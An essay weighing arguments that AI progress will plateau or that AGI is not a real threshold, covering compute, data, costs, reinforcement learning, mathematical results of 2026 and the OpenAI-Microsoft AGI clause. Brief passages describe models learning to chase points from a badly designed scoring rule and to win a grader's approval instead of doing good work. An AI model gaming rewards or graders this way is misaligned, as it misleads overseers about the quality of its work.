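In December 2024 Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?* argued that models had begun to exhaust the world's easily accessible training data and that improvements were slowing. Nick Potkalitsky, who wrote it, relied on reports that Orion, OpenAI's next model, had improved only modestly on GPT-4. He was right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, but his forecast of a plateau failed within months. He had dismissed the gains of o1, then brand new, as optimization rather than a fundamental advance, and the same line of work produced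 o3 a few months later. On Anthropic's index, the score of OpenAI's best released model rose from 149 with o3 to 176.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

Developers got around the shortage partly by generating new data. In one common method, a model writes many solutions to a problem, an automatic checker discards the wrong ones, and the next model trains on the rest. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Without a reliable checker, the next model would also learn the first one's mistakes.

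Models can also learn in practice environments, which are simulated workplaces or puzzles with a scoring rule. A model generates its own training data by acting in them. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of these environments. Kaplan warns that even one badly designed scoring rule can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task, so good environments take skill to build. For many kinds of training, well-designed tasks are now scarcer than text.

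More training data does not guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, which is further evidence against a hard data limit. But OpenAI measured that loss on its own code. Code is the easiest kind of text to generate and check automatically, so a shortage of good history books or legal argument might not show up in this measurement.

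### Chips, memory and electricity

Training a model takes many chips running together, and memory limits them as much as arithmetic does. To produce each new token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time reading them than computing with them. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model has to write long attempts token by token before they can be scored. The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore reduced the demand for text but increased the demand for fast memory.

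Electricity is a simpler limit. Suppose a company's largest site draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the company triples its power use every year. After five years it would need 243 gigawatts, roughly half of what the United States consumes on average. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, so power demand would grow more slowly than computing power. Still, with exponential growth at anything like recent rates, demand would reach the capacity of the whole grid within a decade. Long before that, developers have to wait for power lines and substations, which often take longer to build than the data centre.

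Local consent may be harder to get than equipment. The AI100 panel notes a growing backlash against data centre construction in the United States, and Constantin writes that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. Companies can build where there is less opposition, but each refusal delays them.

The best reply to these arguments is that the leading models need less computing power than outsiders assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do 10^26 operations in about a month. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run, because so much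 of the progress has come from better algorithms.

Anthropic's figure doesn't remove the limit, because it covers only single training runs. Companies also use enormous amounts of computing power on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said on a podcast that such experiments are essential before committing to a long and costly pretraining run. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore slow the search for better algorithms, which are supposed to make up for the shortage. OpenAI still bets on size, since Astra's training run was its largest by far.

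### Money

Forecasts of training costs have been as unreliable as forecasts of a data shortage. Potkalitsky reported in 2024 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought training costs might reach $100 billion the following year. Single runs appear to cost far less. At the chip speed assumed above and a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. This rough estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and experiments, but the true cost would have to be several hundred times higher to reach $100 billion.

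The financial limit therefore concerns total spending more than the price of any one model. The AI100 panel writes that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and that "AI is not yet paying its way". Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, so a lot of wealth depends on continued spending.

Optimists can reply that revenue is growing fast. *METR Time Horizons* put AI companies' revenue growth at around tenfold a year at the start of 2026. Growth like that can justify heavy losses, but it can't last, because at that rate a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach $1 trillion in two years. Companies can keep spending on the scale of trillions only if AI takes over a sizeable share of the world's paid work or investors keep expecting it to.

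Money can also run out more suddenly than chips or electricity, because investors can withdraw within a quarter. After a crash, companies could keep improving existing models with the chips they had, but computing power would stop growing rapidly. A company that had relied on building ever more data centres to offset the diminishing returns from scale would have to rely on better algorithms alone. This seems the most plausible way for returns to scale to produce a real plateau, because it could happen without anyone hitting a physical limit, if the next improvement looked worth less than it cost.

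### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

Reinforcement learning kept AI progress going when pretraining became expensive, but there is a good argument that it can't do so for long. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, companies spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they could increase that spending many times over without adding much to their total costs.

Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9%. A second tenfold increase almost doubles the total, to 200, and a third multiplies it by five and a half, to 1,100. After that, reinforcement learning uses most of the compute and can grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips.

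Ord adds that reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently. The model may write tens of thousands of tokens and gets feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token.

He also compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, which plot its scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the computing power used to reason about each problem and the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Giving a reasoning model 100 times more computing power per problem typically raises its score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. The line for reinforcement learning is only half as steep, at 15 points for each tenfold increase. Gaining the same 60 points through training would therefore take 10,000 times as much computing power, which is the square of 100. This difference looks smaller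 on the charts because they show computing power on a logarithmic scale.

Someone has to pay for extra reasoning every time a model does a task. If recent progress came mostly from models thinking for longer, users would be paying steeply more for each improvement. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of it probably didn't come this way. One test is whether the cost of running models on a fixed set of tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it did, Ord would be right.

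When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI reported that large-scale reinforcement learning still followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining after a further tenfold increase in compute. That agrees with Ord's charts, but OpenAI and Ord disagree about how many more tenfold increases a company can afford. Ord thought there was room for about one more before reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining, and for another after that, so he expected only a mild slowdown at first.

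*METR Time Horizons* turned the argument into a forecast with dates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every three and a half months since. The forecast's best guess was that reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of computing power in 2026 or 2027, and that the doubling time would then return to seven months. After that slowdown, time horizons would remain about ten times longer than they would have been without the two years of faster doubling.

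### What happened in 2026

On broad measures of capability, the boost from reinforcement learning had not faded by late 2026. Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models improved at a similar rate, rising about 17 points a year over the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If reinforcement learning had given only a brief boost, progress should have been noticeably slower in the later part of that period.

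The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's also doubled, but only in late 2025. He suspects that both companies went through the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If so, the doubled pace has lasted two years at OpenAI, which is long for a "boost", and part of the industry's rapid progress in 2026 was a one-time gain from Anthropic catching up.

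The record of 2026 is an imperfect test of Ord's argument about reinforcement learning, because pretraining began to improve again that year. Mowshowitz dates the change at OpenAI to GPT-5.3. Gains from reinforcement learning may have started to shrink while gains from pretraining grew, and a combined index wouldn't show this. In that case, Ord could be right about reinforcement learning even though the forecast of a general slowdown was wrong, or at least early.

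The renewed progress from pretraining may also be a one-time gain. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, in the spring of 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a company that has worked through its backlog should expect slower gains afterwards. A series of one-time boosts looks like a steady trend until the boosts stop. Those who expect progress to continue can argue that the next boost could come from AI that speeds up AI research.

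One result supports a narrower version of the argument that returns to scale will run out. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in all but one, an index built from WeirdML. This benchmark consists of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Progress on the index was linear and continued at the same rate after reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. If so, more reinforcement learning improves models mainly in the areas where companies apply it, and each new area needs its own tasks, scoring rules and computing power. Covering all the work that people do would then cost far more than one would expect from the steady rise of a benchmark index.

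## The case that present methods lack something general intelligence needs

Enough money would remove most of the obstacles in the argument from cost. It would not help if current methods fail to produce some ability that general intelligence needs, however much a company spends on them. Critics name different missing abilities, but their arguments share a form:

1. General intelligence requires ability X.
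2. Present methods do not produce X at any scale.
3. Progress on present methods will therefore level off below AGI.

Whether general intelligence requires a given ability depends partly on how it is defined. Chollet treats efficient learning as the essence of intelligence, but a slow learner that did the work well would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Whether present methods produce that ability depends on which methods are included. In 2022 "present methods" meant little more than pretraining, but the term now also covers large-scale reinforcement learning and harnesses with tools and memory. An objection that was sound against the chatbots of 2022 may therefore not apply to an agent that runs on Astra.

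Arguments of this form contain no date. They imply a plateau that lasts until somebody invents the missing part. In the meantime, AI could keep improving at everything that doesn't need that part, so rising benchmark scores refute such an argument only if the benchmark tests for the missing part.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence"), is one of the most thorough versions of this case. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000.

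### Learning after deployment

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skill from experience while working, as people do in a new job. Language models don't do this in the ordinary sense. Their developers freeze the parameters after training, so answering questions doesn't change the model.

The Forum post uses AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of the problem. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, which is limited to 200 players in each region, but then its win rate stopped rising. Some top players suspected that the Grandmasters played it often enough to learn its weaknesses, while AlphaStar learned nothing from them. The author thinks such a program has the advantage in a best-of-five match but would lose it to the human over a hundred games in a month.

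Developers can't simply keep training a model while it is in use, because adjusting its parameters to fit new material tends to damage older skills, and a day's work in one office provides very few examples to learn from.

The best reply is that memory outside the parameters can serve much of the same purpose. A model can read a lot of text at once, and a harness can save notes from one session and supply them in the next. If a client always books travel under marketing, a bookkeeping agent can note that and read it before doing next month's accounts. A harness that preserved earlier reasoning also raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to near perfect.

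An agent's notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A trainee could read everything an experienced negotiator wrote and still negotiate badly. The agent also has to find the right note when it needs it, and a mistaken note can mislead it for months. Cotra and Todd both counted weak long-term memory among the main failings of agents in early 2026. Still, a better harness or a longer context can reduce these failings without any new theory of learning, so it is hard to argue that present methods can't produce this ability at all.

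### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is a measure of how much practice a learner needs to reach a given level. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares this with a hypothetical professional who has played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. Even with this overestimate of human practice, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

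The comparison is less damaging to language models than it seems, because AlphaStar started with no knowledge, whereas a new StarCraft player already knows what a map, an army and a bluff are. A pretrained model also starts with a lot of knowledge, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stressed that a user can often teach it a new task in a sentence or two. Models do far better when judged by how much practice they need for one more task than by how much they have taken in since the start of training.

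Inefficient practice also matters little when a system can do a lot of it in a short time. AlphaStar could play thousands of games at once, so its 60,000 years of play took little calendar time. The objection is strongest where experience is scarce and hard to simulate. The post's example is psychotherapy, where privacy rules leave almost no recordings of sessions, even for teaching students. Private business deals and obscure factory equipment raise the same difficulty. A developer could have one model play the patient while another practises as the therapist, but the practice would be only as realistic as the simulated patient.

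### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks present methods lack a world model, a system that learns how the physical world behaves and can predict the effects of its own actions. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he left Meta to build such systems at his company AMI Labs and calls language models a dead end. He therefore has a commercial interest in the failure of language models, as Brockman and Huang have in their success.

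In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He said the physical world is much less predictable, and that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager learns to drive in a few hours (reported in IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within mapped areas and with remote staff on call.

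LeCun supported the claim in November with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Large models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

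Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next. People who are blind from birth develop ordinary general intelligence without this visual data. They do touch, hear and move around, so LeCun could still be right that general intelligence needs some contact with the physical world. But his calculation weakens the objection that models need far more data than people do. If a small child has already received as much raw data as a frontier model, children don't learn from as little data as the objection assumes, and a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours has had sixteen years of preparation.

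"Text alone" is also out of date as a description of present methods, because developers train models on images, sound and video too. Critics reply that text comes in tokens but video has no such convenient unit, and that a model that predicts every pixel uses much of its capacity on details like the movement of leaves. The Forum post describes learning from video as an unsolved research problem that extra computing power won't fix.

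Google is taking another approach with Genie 4, a model that generates interactive worlds in which agents can practise, and which the company calls "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* objects that an AI can create a convincing fake world without understanding the real one. That is a fair warning, since an agent trained in a world where dropped glasses bounce will expect real glasses to bounce too. The useful test is whether skills learned in the simulation carry over to real machines.

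How much this matters for AGI depends heavily on the definition. *Levels of AGI* counts only non-physical tasks, whereas Gubrud's original definition included running a mine. But some critics think abstract work also requires physical intuition. In a paper cited by IT之家, Tom Zahavy of DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leap of human genius. He proposes letting AI build physical intuition in simulations before it derives formulas or writes code.

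### Unfamiliar situations and new ideas

Generalisation is the ability to act intelligently in situations that the training data did not cover. It differs from breadth of knowledge, though the two are easy to confuse. A model trained on a thousand subjects can discuss all of them without being any better at a new one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attributes poor generalisation to the structure of the models. He told Live Science (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*) that the models are large feedforward circuits, in which information passes once from input to output. Such circuits can represent some concepts only approximately and at enormous size, which leaves gaps. He gives the example that ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs once they find a gap.

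This criticism applies only partly to reasoning models. Each token still comes from a single pass through the network, but each pass takes the earlier output as input, so the computation can run for as many steps as a problem needs. This lets the model work out things that one pass could not, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will detect a gap in its own concepts.

The Forum post's boldest claim about generalisation was that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. The author doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would change this. The claim had the merit of being testable, and it was proved wrong within about six months.

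### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and on 6 October it released hundreds of results at once.

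One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper that night. She wrote in texts that her husband published that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

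The models also contradicted expert opinion. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps for some exponent ω. The method taught in school gives ω = 3, and Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Many specialists were extremely confident that the true value was 2, but OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. A system that only repeated the consensus in its training data would have tried to prove that ω = 2.

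The proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers. Both are sums of products, each made by taking one number from each row and column, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign, which makes it easy to compute. The conjecture is that no similar shortcut exists for the permanent. On 23 November Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications for an n × n permanent needs at least about exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. A polynomial n^k equals exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI released a proof with a slightly weaker bound the same day.

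Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs bypass geometric complexity theory, the research programme people had designed for a closely related question. Both end with diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field, but human mathematicians reuse old techniques too.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November after months of work with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that people did much of the thinking. He argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that an AGI would not have needed such extensive guidance.

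Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports both sides. He saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogue. Claude then "far outpaced" him, making tens of suggestions that left him in awe.

Marcus is right about the Riemann hypothesis, but other results needed much less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In November, three computer scientists published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified and simplified the work.

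Language models can therefore produce correct new ideas. The 2026 results also weaken a broader argument in the Forum post that a system unable to adapt from small amounts of data could not do research as humans do. Either mathematical research needs less of that ability than the author thought, or the models have more of it.

A colleague of the mathematician Olle Häggström has since proposed a harder test, saying that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Almost no human mathematician would pass the test either. A more reasonable version of the objection is that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research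 into days* (2026) notes, and that no computer can check whether a question is worth asking.

### Judgement without a checker

Machines can check mathematical results unusually completely. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of an argument. For *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Because machines can check proofs this thoroughly, proofs are close to ideal material for reinforcement learning.

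The evidence from mathematics therefore shows what models can do with clear and reliable feedback. After the October results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the new system might be a real step toward AGI, or might just exploit Lean and synthetic data without any generality. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky usually disagree about AI, but both think the methods will probably be limited to what can be tested. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

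The mathematical work contains some evidence for such a boundary. Lean does not check exposition, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and full of irrelevant citations. Alpöge published no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

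However, Lean can verify a proof only once someone has written it out. It can't assess whether an unfinished approach is promising, so Claude had to make many choices that no program could check at the time. Training on verifiable results apparently teaches some judgement about the unverifiable steps along the way. But a bad choice in mathematics eventually leads to a proof that fails, whereas a manager who picks one strategy over another may never find out which was better.

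Human or model graders can substitute for a checker as far as they recognise good work, which is often easier than producing it. But a model can learn to get the grader's approval instead of doing good work, including where the grader is wrong, just as it can exploit a badly designed scoring rule. Of all the abilities that present methods are said to lack, judgement without a checker is the candidate that has held up best through 2026. Most definitions of AGI require it, and the year's most impressive results leave it largely untested.

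### What AI researchers expected

People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, as evidence that experts accept some version of this argument. In early 2025, the AAAI asked 475 researchers how likely it was that scaling up large language models would achieve AGI. According to Live Science, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

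The question was narrower than the claims people use it to support. A researcher who expected language models to reach AGI with reinforcement learning or better memory could also have answered that scaling alone was unlikely to succeed. The article also describes AGI as the point where machines learn at least as effectively as humans, a definition that already requires sample efficiency.

The survey is also old by the field's standards. Some respondents cited the fact that GPT-5 had not yet appeared as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it that August. The AI100 panel's doubts about scaling are more recent, but they are the view of only twelve people.

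Experts have recently underestimated what models can do, at least in mathematics. Williams reports that forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. These misses are a reason to give less weight to confident expert claims that present methods can't do something, unless the experts explain why. They don't show that the 76% were wrong about AGI, because present methods get their best feedback in mathematics.

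## The case that AGI is not a real threshold

People who predict a plateau treat AGI as a definite goal that AI may fail to reach. Other critics doubt that there is a definite goal, for two different reasons. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", think the term mainly serves the people who sell and fund the technology. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become very capable, but they think its effects depend on adoption, which will be slow, so no level of ability will mark a sudden change.

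### A term that serves its sellers

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that most definitions suit either the financial interests of those trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe movement. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

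Hanna and Bender see two harms. Belief in AGI makes a program that predicts words look ready to solve hard social problems. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, said we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. The belief also helps to justify large investments and light regulation. Hanna and Bender mention Stargate, the data-centre project that Altman and others announced alongside President Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had just passed. (The Senate later removed it.)

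This is a good reason to distrust announcements of AGI, but the announcements could still be true. Drug companies profit from claiming cures, and some of their drugs do cure people. The description of chatbots as good at one thing is also out of date, since models that began by predicting words proved major theorems in 2026. The point about money still holds, because companies can also oversell capable products.

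In the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He lists three ingredients of such theories: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. He thinks AGI has more or less all of them, but grants that it is "not exactly" a conspiracy and says he isn't dismissing the field's real results.

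The first ingredient is the most serious charge, because a belief that no evidence could count against is not a forecast. Heaven's example is GPT-5. When it disappointed many enthusiasts in August 2025, they pushed back their dates for AGI but still believed that language models would lead to it. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking at McMaster University, sees a parallel with an Arizona group whose members believed they were immortal. When some members died, the others concluded that every death was a suicide.

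But moving a predicted date after bad news is often reasonable. It becomes suspicious only when no amount of bad news would change the conclusion, and sceptics can also hold their view regardless of the evidence. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that the real article of faith is that AGI won't happen.

Heaven has better evidence that the goal was vague from the start. Legg told him he had no especially clear definition in mind when he suggested the name AGI, and was thinking of a field of study more than a thing to build. Milton Mueller, who works on technology policy at Georgia Tech, says companies are racing without an agreed finish line and can promote the myth for as long as investors believe it. A senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the company couldn't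 recruit from Jane Street, a trading firm, and if it were closer, "what's the point?" By that logic, no company should ever announce that AGI has arrived. Brockman more or less did, but he gave up less than it seems because companies had already begun to promise superintelligence next.

### From a new ability to a changed economy

In *AGI is not a milestone*, written for AI Snake Oil in May 2025 after the release of o3, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the weapon changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable when it arrives nor so quick to change the world.

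They think the lack of an agreed definition is a symptom of a deeper problem. People care about AGI for its effects, but a long chain of other changes has to happen before an AI system's abilities produce those effects. Narayanan divides this chain into four stages in his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
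| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Being able to do a task is not the same as doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A test score measures only the first stage. Suppose the threshold for AGI is 90% on a bar exam, and a new model raises the record from 89% to 91%. Nothing changes in a law firm that day. As Narayanan puts it, lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. Before the firm's work changes, somebody has to build a research tool that finds the right cases without inventing any. Lawyers have to learn when to trust it, firms that bill by the hour have to find another way to charge, and courts have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.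 The model that scored 89% would have led to nearly all the same changes.

Narayanan's real-world example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the projected growth to any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

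Speeding up one stage also helps less than one might expect. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, making a fraction p of a process s times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose technical work takes up half the time between a new ability and its economic effect. If AI made that work 100 times faster, the whole process would be 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, times as fast. Even instant technical work would only double the speed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the same reasoning to AI research itself, where the slowest component would limit the gains from automating the rest.

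This argument does not predict a plateau. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 are consistent with it. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had reorganised them.

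They also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. They say this definition describes the world as much as the system, so no laboratory test could establish that a model meets it. A definition based on benchmarks is testable, but companies can train their models to score well on them. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

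Early figures on adoption support Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan's slides give an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. These figures are old, though, and barriers to adoption can fall quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. Their claims about the wider economy have held up better. The writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is far more dangerous than they do, still agreed with them in 2026 that its effects on the labour market had been slow.

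Their reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A gang with a model that can break into hospital computers doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Their argument about misuse therefore rests mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. So a threshold in hacking ability could matter suddenly even if reaching AGI doesn't, and a model might cross it long before anyone called that model AGI.

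*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* offers a more direct challenge, disputing both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Many of the speed limits come from people learning to use a tool. An AI that could do whole jobs might let somebody start a company with no old habits to change, which would then compete with firms that were still adapting. The company would still need customers, permits and someone who is legally liable, so such companies would loosen the limits without removing them all.

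In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology "before strong AGI". They disagree about what comes next, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, AGI was a threshold in OpenAI and Microsoft's commercial relationship, which was worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and therefore when Microsoft's rights to newer technology would end. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

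According to a report by The Information that Willison quotes, the 2023 agreement added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from advertisements around a mediocre chatbot, and a brilliant system that it gave away would never qualify. Hanna and Bender convincingly cite the figure as an example of a definition that suits its makers' finances.

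In October 2025 the companies turned to outside judges. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. A great deal still depended on the answer:

- Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud remained the only one to offer OpenAI's models to developers, until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
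- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

However, the companies had already begun to set terms by date instead of by the arrival of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap, and these payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

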